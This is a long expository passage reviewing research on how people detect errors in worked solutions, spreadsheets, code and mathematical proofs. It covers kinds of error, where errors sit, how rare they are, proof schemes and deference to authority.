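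Chen and colleagues collected some data that come closer to error detection. Their students were learning SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. On a test before the training, two questions asked them to correct incorrect solutions. The researchers later classed students who scored below the group's median on the whole test as novices and the rest as advanced.

| Part of the test before training | Novices (12) | Advanced students (14) |
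|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 42% | 64% |
| Procedures | 82% | 88% |
| Correcting incorrect solutions | 40% | 74% |

The novices were nearly as good as the advanced students at procedures but far worse at correcting errors. This suggests that being able to carry out a method is not enough to correct someone else's failed attempt at it. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the correction questions made up a third of the marks used to identify the novices. The students also knew that the solutions were wrong, so the scores don't measure whether they would have noticed the errors on their own.

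Half of the novices then studied a mixture that included erroneous examples, and the other half studied only correct examples alongside the same number of problems. Scores on the correction questions rose from 39% to 88% in the half that saw errors and from 42% to 57% in the other half. Each half had only six novices, and 38 of the original 64 participants had dropped out before the final test, so this apparently large effect is uncertain. When Chen and colleagues compared the gains of the two conditions for novices and advanced students together, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

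In medicine, a worked example can be a patient's case with the reasoning that leads to a diagnosis. Kopp, Stark and colleagues (2009), in *Self-Regulated Learning with Case-Based Worked Examples*, randomly assigned 30 medical students to learn from cases with errors and 31 to learn from correct ones. They then tested diagnostic knowledge with multiple-choice questions, problems about the key decisions in a case, and longer problem-solving tasks. The students who had seen errors did better, but not significantly. They also reported a significantly higher mental load and felt they had learned less.

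With about 30 students in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of around 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit. None of the three kinds of test measured how many errors the students had found in the cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether they missed the errors or found them and gained little.

### Ranking solutions without understanding them

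Even readers with no relevant training can often say which of two solutions is better. Jones and Alcock gave 193 of the first-year students pairs of answers to the question about the three-piece function and asked them to choose the one that showed better conceptual understanding, without providing marking criteria. Mathematics lecturers and postgraduates judged the same scripts, as did nine social science doctoral students who had never taken a calculus course. A statistical model turned each group's choices into scores that ranked 168 scripts from worst to best.

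| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One group of experts with another | 0.86 |
| First-year students with experts | 0.77 |
| One group of first-year students with another | 0.72 |
| Non-mathematicians with experts | 0.64 |

Jones and Alcock had expected the non-mathematicians to do badly, and were surprised by their correlation of 0.64, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. It was significantly lower than the first-year students' 0.77, but the gap is small given that the non-mathematicians could not have answered the question at all.

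The non-mathematicians achieved this without following the mathematics. In interviews, they justified their choices by presentation alone. One preferred a script for its structure and clearer diagrams but admitted not really understanding the maths. An expert, by contrast, marked a script down because its author had wrongly called the function continuous at all points.

Presentation is a useful guide to quality when better students also write longer and clearer answers. Jones and Alcock used the file size of each scanned page as a rough measure of length, and it correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' ranking and the non-mathematicians'. Length can't fully explain the agreement between the two rankings, because if it were all they had in common, they would correlate at only about 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20. Neatness, layout and diagrams probably account for some of the rest. The students received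 the question six days before the test and were advised to write clearly, label diagrams and think about layout, so those who prepared well had reason to improve their presentation as well as their mathematics. The non-mathematicians would have had much less to judge by if all the scripts had looked equally good.

They were also more consistent than the experts. On a measure of how well a group's choices fit a single order, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.97, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 for the two expert groups. This suggests that they were responding to something definite that only partly overlapped with conceptual understanding. *comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which assessors who simply counted words would agree very well with each other but would not be measuring quality.

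Finding an error requires more than this kind of ranking does. A ranking could match the experts' perfectly even if every script contained the same mistake. If one shirt solution gives $96 with a neat explanation and another gives $96 with none, a reader can correctly prefer the neat one and still believe that the shirt cost $96. Ranking also doesn't require a threshold for doubt. Ana and Ben differed in how much doubt they needed before calling a solution flawed, but a reader choosing between two scripts only has to notice which one raises less doubt.

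The correlation of 0.64 also reflects the pooled judgments of nine people. Each script appeared in about 14 of the non-mathematicians' comparisons on average, and pooling cancels out many individual mistakes, a benefit that someone reading a solution alone doesn't have. If nine people each independently choose the better of two scripts 60% of the time, a majority vote picks it about 73% of the time.

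Jones and Wheadon (2015) tested how much the comparison itself contributes. In their peer assessment exercise, comparing scripts without any criteria gave acceptable reliability and validity, but judging them in absolute terms gave poor results on both. Checking a single worked solution is an absolute judgement. A novice given two solutions with different answers knows that they cannot both be right, but may still choose the wrong one because it is better presented.

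## How the type, position and rarity of errors affect detection

Whether a reader finds an error depends on the error as well as on what the reader knows. Someone who understands discounts may spot a division mistake at once but not notice that the solution leaves out one of the problem's conditions. The same mistake may also be harder to find in some parts of a solution than in others, or when the reader has seen so few wrong solutions that they no longer expect one.

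### Six kinds of error

Errors in worked solutions fall roughly into six kinds, each of which requires a different check.

| Kind of error | Example | What the reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in calculating or copying | 80 ÷ 0.8 = 110 | Redo the calculation, or compare the number with its source |
| False statement | "91 is a prime number" | Know the fact or test it (91 = 7 × 13) |
| Wrong principle | Adding 20% of the sale price to undo a 20% discount | Identify the rule behind the step and know when it applies |
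| Invalid warrant | "√1, √2, √3, … keeps increasing, so it passes every number" | Ask why the second claim follows from the first, though both are true |
| Missing case or step | Solving x² = 9 and giving only x = 3 | Work out what a complete solution would contain |
| Proof of the wrong statement | Giving the size of the discount when the question asks for the original price | Compare the beginning and end with the problem |

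The shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount can illustrate three of these. Here is a solution with a slip:

Step 1: The sale price is 80% of the original price.
Step 2: 80 ÷ 0.8 = 110, so the original price was $110.

Anyone with a calculator can find this error, even if they know nothing about discounts. The earlier $96 solution uses a wrong principle, which no one can find by checking the arithmetic.

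As an example of an omission, suppose the customer also used a $4 voucher after the discount and then paid $80. Someone writes "80 ÷ 0.8 = 100, so the original price was $100." The correct calculation is 84 ÷ 0.8 = 105. The solution's arithmetic is right and nothing in it looks unfinished, so to find the error, the reader has to return to the problem and notice that the solution leaves out the voucher.

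The six kinds overlap, partly because writers choose how much to write down. For example, the wrong principle in the $96 solution would become a false statement if the writer stated it. Researchers also divide errors differently to suit their material. Zhou and colleagues used nine types for solutions to school word problems, while research on spreadsheets often uses three.

### Errors in program code

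A computer program resembles a worked solution in that later lines use the results of earlier ones. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students example programs with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. A syntactic error breaks the rules for writing code. In a program for the shirt problem, "price = 80 / (1 - 0.2" has one because the closing bracket is missing. A semantic error makes the code do the wrong thing. For example, "price = 80 * 1.2" is properly written but gives the wrong price, $96.

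In a study by Beege and colleagues, novice programming students corrected syntactic errors fairly accurately but rarely detected semantic ones. Working with syntactic errors also improved their learning, while working with semantic errors had no effect. Beege and colleagues attribute this lack of effect to semantic errors being too difficult for novices to find and fix.

The experiment compared simple syntactic errors with complex semantic ones, so it can't separate the effect of type from that of complexity. A plus sign in place of a minus sign is a simple semantic error that many beginners might notice. But the result fits what each kind of check requires. A reader can find a missing bracket by looking at the line itself, but to find a semantic error they need an independent idea of what the line should calculate.

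### Errors in spreadsheets

More evidence on types of error comes from spreadsheets. Most formulas in a spreadsheet use the results of other cells, much as steps in a solution use earlier steps. In a typical experiment, researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet and ask people to find them. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that participants found 60% of the errors on average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people. This figure counts individual errors, so it is stricter than a hit rate for whole solutions. Someone who finds only one of eight errors can still correctly call the spreadsheet flawed.

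Panko divides spreadsheet errors into mechanical errors (such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell), logic errors (from wrong mathematics or a misunderstanding of the subject) and omissions. In one of his studies, participants had to work out the cost of a wall that two workers would build in three eight-hour days. The job takes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour, but people often left out one of the three numbers. Someone who forgets the second worker correctly calculates 3 × 8 = 24, but that covers only one worker's hours.

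Planted errors may differ from those that people make naturally. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) therefore used 44 spreadsheets that business undergraduates had built from a word problem. The spreadsheets contained 97 errors that the students had made themselves. Other undergraduates each inspected one spreadsheet and were told beforehand that it might or might not contain errors. They found 54 of the errors, or 56%.

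The researchers separated planning errors, where the student had the wrong idea before typing anything, from execution errors, where the student had a sound plan but entered it wrongly. Inspectors found 39 of 81 planning errors (48%) and 11 of 16 execution errors (69%). With so few execution errors, this gap could easily be due to chance. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the two groups add up to all 97 errors although the researchers say they could not reliably classify four of them. Still, most of the natural errors were planning errors, so a test made up mainly of typing mistakes would give a poor idea of how well people find the errors that others actually make.

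In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a spreadsheet adapted from an experiment by Howe and Simkin. The table shows the share of each kind of error that Bishop and McDaid's participants corrected and that Howe and Simkin's students detected.

| Kind of error | Professionals (13) | Students (34) | Howe and Simkin's students (228) |
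|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as a misspelling | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| Breaking a stated company rule | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Data entry, such as a negative value | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Formula | 79% | 63% | 54% |

The results differ most for clerical errors, which should be easy to see. Howe and Simkin had told their students that the spreadsheet might contain spelling errors. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in such errors, and most of the professionals thought them irrelevant. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the number of clerical errors, but the size of the gap suggests that many people weren't looking for misspellings or didn't think them worth correcting.

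The professionals did much better than Bishop and McDaid's students at finding errors in formulas and company rules, but only slightly better on clerical and data entry errors. This is roughly what one would expect if spreadsheet practice helps people judge the logic of a calculation more than it helps them notice odd entries. An earlier study by Galletta and others found no such advantage on formulas. Bishop and McDaid suggest this may be because participants in that study rated their own expertise.

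Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, asked 113 business students to find eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. The students found about half. Those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the resulting numbers. Students who worked on paper found more errors than those who worked on a screen, but took longer.

### Why some omissions are easier to see than others

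Errors of the same type can differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Aurigemma and Panko report an experiment by Anderson in which 65 experienced spreadsheet users looked for 15 planted errors and found 37% of them on average. Two of the errors were typing mistakes. In one, a formula contained the number 25 instead of the cell name C25, and 55% of participants found it. Only 32% found the other, which was in the data. A bare number probably looks odd among the cell names in a formula, but a wrong number in a list of data can look like any other, so the reader has to compare it with its source.

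Omissions also vary in how easy they are to find. Panko considers them especially dangerous because people rarely detect them. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, describes a company with ten important costs whose spreadsheet has a row for only nine. He uses the example to explain why error-checking software would miss the problem, but a person who examines only the existing rows has the same difficulty. In Anderson's experiment, however, the detection rate for a variable missing from a formula was 58%, slightly higher than for any other error.

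These claims are compatible if detection depends on whether the work contains a sign that something is missing. When a formula leaves out a variable, the spreadsheet may still contain a labelled number that the reader would expect the formula to use. If the developer never entered a cost, the spreadsheet contains no such number. In the shirt example, the voucher appears in the problem but not in the solution, so a reader will probably find the omission only if they reread the problem.

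Results from groups of readers also show that some errors are much harder to find than others. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports an experiment in which 60 undergraduates looked for eight planted errors. Students working alone caught 63% of the errors. Groups of three caught 83%, entirely by pooling what their members had already found. If every error had been equally hard, three students should together have found 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The lower figure would make sense if most students missed the same few errors, because extra readers help little with an error that nearly everyone misses. For example, if students found half of the errors 95% of the time and the other half 31% of the time, they would still average 63% alone, but groups of three would find only 84%.

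### Early errors and distant contradictions

In 1979, the psychologist Ellen Markman tested whether primary school children noticed contradictions in short essays. One essay said that there is no light at the bottom of the ocean, and that some fish there recognise their food by its colour. In the explicit version, the essay also said that fish can't see colours in the dark. In the implicit version, children had to work this out. They noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones, but many missed both.

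Epstein, Glenberg and Bradley (1984) later varied the distance between conflicting sentences. They proposed that a reader notices a contradiction only when both sentences are active in their mind at the same time, which is called coactivation. Sentences in between make this less likely.

A worked solution can contain either kind of contradiction. If an author writes that the discount applies to the original price and then takes 20% of the sale price, the conflict is explicit. In the usual $96 solution, it is implicit because the reader must supply the fact that the discount applies to the original price. Coactivation suggests that even an explicit conflict would be harder to notice if the two lines were a page apart. But the experiments used prose, and readers of a solution can go back and compare steps. Many errors in solutions also don't contradict anything the author wrote. The experiments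 give a reason to test whether position affects detection in worked solutions, but they don't show that it does.

An early error also affects the steps after it. Suppose the shirt problem asks for the cost of three shirts at full price, plus $5 for delivery:

Step 1: 20% of 80 is 16.
Step 2: 80 + 16 = 96, so a shirt costs $96 at full price.
Step 3: 3 × 96 = 288.
Step 4: 288 + 5 = 293, so the total is $293.

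The total should be $305, but steps 3 and 4 correctly use the wrong number from step 2, so someone who starts checking at step 3 will find no inconsistency. For this reason, Aurigemma and Panko counted an error only in the cell where it first occurred, not in later cells that it made wrong. Localisation likewise means identifying the step where the error first occurred.

It isn't obvious whether early or late errors should be harder to find. After an early error, a run of consistent steps might reassure the reader that the early part was right. But an early error also has more steps in which to produce an absurd result, such as a negative price, that makes the reader go back and look for it.

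In two cases that Bishop and McDaid recorded, participants needed information from elsewhere in the spreadsheet. In one, a formula gave a warning when expenses exceeded 7,000, although the spreadsheet's instructions set the limit at 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the formula exactly twice, and none corrected it the second time. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't examine the number.

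The other formula used a wrong figure from a different worksheet. Again 38% of the professionals corrected it, but a further 46% noticed the error and replaced it with another wrong formula, so most of them found an error that involved two worksheets. This comparison covers only two formulas and 13 people, and Bishop and McDaid did not test the same error in different positions, which a proper test of position would require.

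Readers also miss errors in places they never examine. Among the 44 people with usable recordings, the proportion of cells inspected for more than 0.3 seconds accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. More capable people may look at more cells, so this doesn't prove that wider coverage would help everyone. According to Aurigemma and Panko, software teams limit each inspection session to about 100 lines of code because longer inspections find a smaller share of the errors.

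### When experts disagree about a gap

A solution to the shirt problem might leave out the division: "The sale price is 80% of the original price, so the original price was $100." Most adults would accept this, but a teacher who set the problem to give practice in division might not. Whether the missing step is an error depends on what the reader can reasonably be expected to fill in.

*Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) lists mistakes by mathematicians, including its own author. It defines "error" broadly enough to include an unjustified assumption or a gap that needs filling.

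Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was valid, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed participants a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting the argument, but those who had accepted it usually kept to their verdict. If they had merely overlooked the problem, many more would probably have changed their minds, so most seem to have thought it didn't make the argument invalid.

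Mathematicians agree about the validity of some kinds of argument more than others. In Weber and Czocher's (2019) *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, 94 mathematicians evaluated five arguments. They disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) review earlier research in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* and conclude that mathematicians do not always agree about gaps, but tend to spot false claims and proofs of the converse. Researchers studying error detection therefore have a firmer basis for calling an argument wrong when it contains a false statement than when it leaves something out.

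In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians' evaluations of identical arguments varied depending on whether the arguments were attributed to mathematicians or undergraduates. They may have seen a gap as a sensible abbreviation when they thought a colleague had written the argument, but as a lack of understanding when they thought a student had.

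The choice of standard can change what a study appears to show about novices. In Inglis and Alcock's eye-movement study, for example, the mathematicians split over argument C, which leaves its last step unsupported. Here are the students' results on arguments A to D and the argument about primes, scored in both ways:

| Status of argument C | Students' hit rate | Students' false alarm rate | d′ |
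|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 56% | 39% | 0.4 |
| Correct | 48% | 58% | −0.3 |

If C is flawed, the students have some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, but if it is correct, the same answers mean that they reject correct arguments more often than flawed ones. With only five arguments, neither value of d′ measures ability precisely, but the change of sign shows how much the result can depend on one disputed case. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting results for disputed gaps separately.

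### When errors are rare

Most experiments contain far more errors than people usually meet when reading solutions, so readers may seem more vigilant in them than they ordinarily are. The best-known reason to suspect this is a 2005 visual search study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later attributed the effect mainly to a change in threshold. When tools were rare, people became more willing to say that no tool was present, but their ability to distinguish images with tools from those without changed little.

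A change like this can be sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose Ben, the hypothetical reader who rejected 60% of flawed solutions and 10% of correct ones, raises his threshold by half a standard deviation because he rarely sees errors. He now rejects only 40% of flawed solutions, but also only 4% of correct ones. If one solution in ten is flawed, the share of his verdicts that are right rises from 87% to 91%, even though he misses more errors.

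Checking a solution differs from searching an image in ways that could weaken the effect. People looking for a tool in an image can usually recognise one when they see it, but a novice may look straight at a faulty step and not recognise the fault, however often errors occur. Visual-search experiments also involve long series of quick decisions, while a person may read only a few solutions in a week and spend several minutes on each. On the other hand, checking a solution takes more effort than glancing at an image, so readers who expect no error have more to gain from stopping early.

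The spreadsheet experiments can't show whether rarity matters, because none of them varied how often errors occurred while keeping everything else the same. Aurigemma and Panko's inspectors found 56% of the natural errors in their spreadsheets, which had a little over two each, although they had not been told that there were any. This is close to the rates in experiments with planted errors, but those experiments used different spreadsheets and errors, and two errors in a student's spreadsheet are not rare.

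Errors can also be rare in individual steps even when most solutions contain one. Panko reports that across 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people made errors in an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. If errors occur independently, a calculation that depends on 25 such cells has a 63% chance (1 − 0.961²⁵) of containing at least one error. Yet a person checking cell by cell would find about 25 correct cells for every faulty one. If rarity makes readers less vigilant, the same could happen to people who check a long solution line by line, even when they know it is probably wrong.

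The errors readers notice also affect how rare they think errors are. With his higher threshold, Ben catches four out of ten flawed solutions, and he never learns about the other six unless something goes wrong later. Panko describes the same problem among people who build spreadsheets, who remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many remain. Readers who judge by the errors they have caught may conclude that solutions are more reliable than they are, and check the next one less carefully.

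## When examples and authority are accepted as proof

A reader can check every step of an argument correctly and still accept something that isn't a proof, because they expect too little of one. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from 0 upwards, and this argument for it:

Line 1: When n is 0, 1, 2 or 3, n² + n + 41 equals 41, 43, 47 or 53, all of which are prime.
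Line 2: It is also prime for every n from 4 to 39.
Line 3: So n² + n + 41 is always prime.

The first two lines are true, and a reader can check them against a list of primes. But when n = 40, the formula gives 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41, which is not prime.

The warrant for line 3 is that a pattern which holds 40 times in a row will always hold. A reader who accepts the argument may well have noticed that line 3 needed a warrant, and may have inferred the right one. Their mistake is judging that warrant good enough. Teaching them more about primes wouldn't necessarily help, because they could make the same mistake on any topic. They need a stricter standard, under which a claim about infinitely many numbers requires a reason that covers all of them.

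The same 40 calculations would prove a smaller claim, that the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. The single case n = 40 disproves the general claim. Whether examples can prove or disprove a claim depends on which cases it covers, so the reader has to check its wording.

### What convinces students

In 1998, Harel and Sowder proposed an influential classification of what convinces students, mainly college mathematics majors. They call its categories proof schemes. Liu (2016), in *What do Eighth Grade Students Look For When Determining if a Mathematical Argument is Convincing?*, summarises the three main ones. The table applies them to the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even.

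| Proof scheme | What convinces the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External | The appearance or author of the argument | "It's in the textbook, and it uses algebra" |
| Empirical | Examples or a mental image | "2 + 6 = 8 and 4 + 6 = 10, so it works" |
| Analytical | Reasoning that would work in every case, or definitions and earlier results | "2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is a multiple of 2" |

One person can use different schemes on different problems. For example, a student may insist on theorems in geometry but feel fully convinced by a few examples in number theory. Liu points out that the classification doesn't explain this difference.

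The written argument also doesn't show which scheme its reader used. One person who reads "6 + 10 = 16" may notice only that 16 is even. Another may see that 6 is three pairs and 10 is five pairs, which together make eight pairs, and that any two even numbers would combine the same way. The second reader has nearly found a proof, as some of Weber's mathematicians did from a single example. If researchers record only that both readers accepted the example, they will count both as making the same mistake.

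### How often novices accept examples

In *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers*, Martin and Harel (1989) asked 101 trainee elementary school teachers, all taking a second-year university mathematics course, to judge arguments for either a familiar or an unfamiliar statement. For each statement, more than half accepted an argument from examples as a valid mathematical proof. More than 60% accepted a correct deductive argument, but many also accepted an incorrect one (38% for the familiar statement and 52% for the unfamiliar one).

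The trainees rejected the incorrect deduction 62% of the time for the familiar statement and 48% for the unfamiliar one, and they rejected the correct deduction less than 40% of the time. These rates give a rough estimate of d′, which measures how well the group could tell incorrect deductions from correct ones. It was at least about 0.6 for the familiar statement and 0.2 for the unfamiliar one. Neither value is high, and the lower one suggests that many trainees had little basis for judging a deduction when they didn't know the topic.

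Over a third of the trainees accepted both an argument from examples and a correct deduction. About this much overlap would be expected if the two verdicts were independent, since acceptance rates of 50% and 60% would give an overlap of 30%, and the actual rates were both somewhat higher. So the trainees don't seem to have split into one group that trusted examples and another that trusted deduction.

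School pupils may find one kind of argument convincing but know that a teacher would want another. *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra* (Healy and Hoyles, 2000) surveyed high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds. Pupils tended to think that algebraic arguments would earn the best mark. For themselves, they preferred arguments they could evaluate and found convincing and explanatory, which ruled out algebra. In their own proofs they mostly gave examples, although most of them knew that examples have limits. The most successful pupils wrote their proofs in everyday language.

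A pupil who believes that algebra earns marks but can't evaluate it can judge it only by how it looks when checking someone else's work.

Stylianou, Blanton and Rotou (2015), in *Undergraduate Students' Understanding of Proof*, found that appearance still matters at university. They tested 535 students at six American universities, most of them in a first or second calculus course and none with a formal course on proof. Each conjecture came with four arguments. For the sum of two even numbers, these were a list of sums, an explanation in words, some algebra, and a picture of counters arranged in pairs. Surface features strongly influenced which arguments the students chose, although a large number of students also recognised the central role of deductive proof. (The article's own list of sums contains a slip, 56 + 230 = 282. The correct total is 286, but both numbers are even, so a reader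 who is only looking for even answers has no reason to notice.)

Students who distrust arguments from examples may still accept a faulty algebraic one. Liu asked eight American eighth-graders to rank four arguments for each of five conjectures, from most to least convincing. Allen, who was in an honours algebra class, ranked the argument from examples last for three of the five. One of those three conjectures was false, though the counterexamples were hard to find, and Allen ranked an algebraic argument for it first. He had to rank one of the arguments first, so this doesn't prove that he believed it, but his low opinion of examples did not help him find the fault in the algebra.

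### Convincing and valid

Some students who seem to accept examples as proof may be answering a different question from the one the researcher meant. In *Semantic contamination and mathematical proof*, Mejía-Ramos and Inglis (2010) distinguish between finding an argument convincing and finding it valid. Readers find an argument convincing if it raises their belief in the conclusion above some threshold. They find it valid if they think it meets the mathematical community's criteria, which usually means accurate logic from appropriate premises.

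A person can reasonably be convinced by evidence that isn't a proof. Someone who has seen 40 primes in a row has some reason to expect another, and betting on another prime each time would have been right 39 times out of 40. Mathematicians also find some numerical evidence convincing without calling it proof. Mejía-Ramos and Inglis give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

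They also describe a 1999 study in which Segal asked first-year undergraduates for both judgments. To measure conviction, she had students choose between "this convinces me of the result" and "this does not convince me of the result", and stressed that she wanted their personal view. To measure validity, she told them that a proof is an argument for persuading one's enemies, rather than one's friends or oneself, and asked whether each argument proved the result. Midway through their first year, over half of the students judged each argument from examples to be convincing but invalid. Their two judgments of deductive arguments usually agreed.

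Most of Segal's students knew that the examples were not a proof. They would have looked much worse if she had asked only whether the examples convinced them and counted every "yes" as a failure to spot a non-proof.

### Whether a non-proof can prove

Segal clearly stated in her instructions which judgment she wanted. Mejía-Ramos and Inglis wondered how students respond to a more neutral question. They noticed that English speakers use the noun "proof" and the verb "prove" in different settings. In a large collection of recorded speech, the noun made up 54% of the uses in specialist settings such as lectures and business meetings, but only 35% in everyday talk. The researchers predicted that the noun would make students think about validity and the verb about conviction.

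In two experiments, researchers recruited mathematics students at highly ranked American universities, 220 for one and 241 for the other. They randomly assigned each student to answer either "Is the argument a proof of the claim?" or "Does the argument prove the claim?"

| Argument | "A proof of the claim": yes | "Prove the claim": yes |
|---|---|---|
| Picture for 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 | 46% | 60% |
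| Picture for Young's inequality | 31% | 44% |
| Indirect argument about divisibility by 3 | 83% | 92% |
| Direct argument about diagonal matrices | 91% | 90% |

The sum in the top row shows why pictures suit this test. A typical picture divides a square into quarters, shades one, leaves two blank, and treats the last the same way, repeatedly. At every stage the shaded part is one of three equal pieces, so it is easy to believe that a third of the square ends up shaded. A formal proof would have to show that the running totals (1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on) get arbitrarily close to 1/3, which the picture doesn't do. The mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study disagreed about whether a visual argument was valid, so a student who answers "yes" has not necessarily made a mistake.

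More students accepted each picture when the question used the verb "prove" rather than the noun "proof", as Mejía-Ramos and Inglis had predicted. This suggests that some people would say an argument proves a claim but isn't a proof of it. However, no student answered both versions, so the evidence comes only from comparing groups.

The indirect argument is adapted from argument B, the correct proof that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The effect of wording was surprising here because a correct proof should be both convincing and valid. Perhaps the noun "proof" made students demand more certainty before they said "yes", rather than leading them to judge validity instead of conviction. Mejía-Ramos and Inglis prefer another explanation. Argument B shows that if 3 does not divide n, then 3 does not divide n², which is logically equivalent to the theorem. Some students may have agreed that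 this proved the theorem but called it a proof of the equivalent statement, not of the theorem itself.

Students' responses to the argument about diagonal matrices help distinguish between these explanations. The argument is direct, and students accepted it equally often under both wordings, whereas a general change of threshold should have affected it too. But with about 120 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about seven percentage points, so this result is stronger evidence against a large change of threshold than a small one.

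### Why the studies disagree

In *Mathematics Majors' Perceptions of Conviction, Validity, and Proof*, Weber (2010) reports that successful mathematics students rarely accepted examples as proof. This seems to conflict with Martin and Harel's result that more than half of their trainee teachers did.

Age is unlikely to be the reason, since Healy and Hoyles's pupils were several years younger than the university trainees and mostly knew that examples have limits.

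Wording doesn't explain much either. The difference between conviction and validity probably accounts for some of the enthusiasm for examples in studies that ask students what they would write or what persuades them, but Martin and Harel asked about mathematical correctness, which should have directed the trainees towards validity. In Mejía-Ramos and Inglis's experiments, the largest difference from changing the wording was 14 percentage points, for a picture, which is too small to turn "more than half" into "rarely".

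Training is a more likely explanation. Mathematics majors take courses in which lecturers explain that examples are not enough, and trainee elementary teachers have usually taken fewer of these courses. But people who choose to study mathematics may already differ from those who don't before they take any course. These researchers used different arguments and questions, so comparing their studies can't separate the effect of the courses from those earlier differences.

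Weber's students often accepted incorrect deductions, and 38% to 52% of Martin and Harel's trainees accepted them too. So a student who has learned that examples aren't proof has one less reason to accept bad arguments, but still has to find the faulty step in an argument that looks deductive.

### What mathematicians take on trust

Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that some mathematicians sometimes become highly convinced by examples or by authority. In their view, teachers rely on too simple a picture of mathematicians when they tell students not to believe a claim just because an authority has made it.

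In Mejía-Ramos and Weber's survey of American mathematicians, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because an academic journal had published it. In *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, Dreher and Heinze (2018) warn against reading too much into this figure, because only 28% of the sample were faculty and more than half had never refereed a paper.

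Dreher and Heinze surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany. At least 114 were full professors. The mathematicians rated, on a six-point scale, four kinds of reason for assuming in their own work that a theorem is valid. They agreed most strongly with having checked the proof step by step. They agreed moderately that it was enough for other mathematicians to have checked the proof in sufficient numbers, or to have checked part of it themselves. Publication in a refereed journal also received moderate agreement, but the lowest of the four.

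Full professors relied less on journals than postdocs did, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Mathematicians who had refereed at least three papers also trusted journals less than those who had refereed none. Seeing how refereeing works may make people more cautious, but the second comparison is weak evidence because only seven participants said they had no refereeing experience.

A minority of the mathematicians rejected every reason except their own step-by-step check. The rest split into two groups of almost equal size. One relied more on partial checks than on journals, and the other relied more on journals. These findings are self-reported, and mathematicians may overstate how much they check.

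The survey covers which theorems mathematicians are willing to use, so it doesn't show that they would let a famous name decide whether an argument they are reading is valid. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, came closer to testing this. They showed undergraduates and research mathematicians the same arguments, with either an expert mathematician or no one named as the source. In some cases, both groups found the argument more persuasive when the expert was named. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that authority makes a difference only when the reader is uncertain about the argument. If so, it should influence novices more often than experts, because novices are uncertain about more arguments.

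### A calculator that gives wrong answers

People can also defer to a machine. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave American undergraduates an on-screen calculator programmed to give wrong answers to certain problems. The students thought they were helping to test a tutoring program, and nobody asked them to look for errors, so any checking they did was unprompted.

In the first study, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. In the second, it added 120% to the same two and gave impossible answers to two extra problems. LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious if they entered the calculation again or replaced the calculator's answer with the right one.

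| Study | Calculation | Correct answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 1 | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 2 | 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 2 | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| 2 | −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

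Most of these students could presumably have worked out that 1942 to 1994 is about 50 years, but in the first study about four in five of those who used the calculator accepted 60. Only four of the 120 students with the faulty calculator said at the end that they had been suspicious of it.

Another 120 students used a calculator that worked properly, and only two of them re-entered the subtraction. Taking that 2% as the false alarm rate and 21% as the hit rate gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a bias, c, of about 1.5. These figures are rough because the false alarm rate depends on two people, but they suggest that the students had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones and needed a lot of doubt before they acted.

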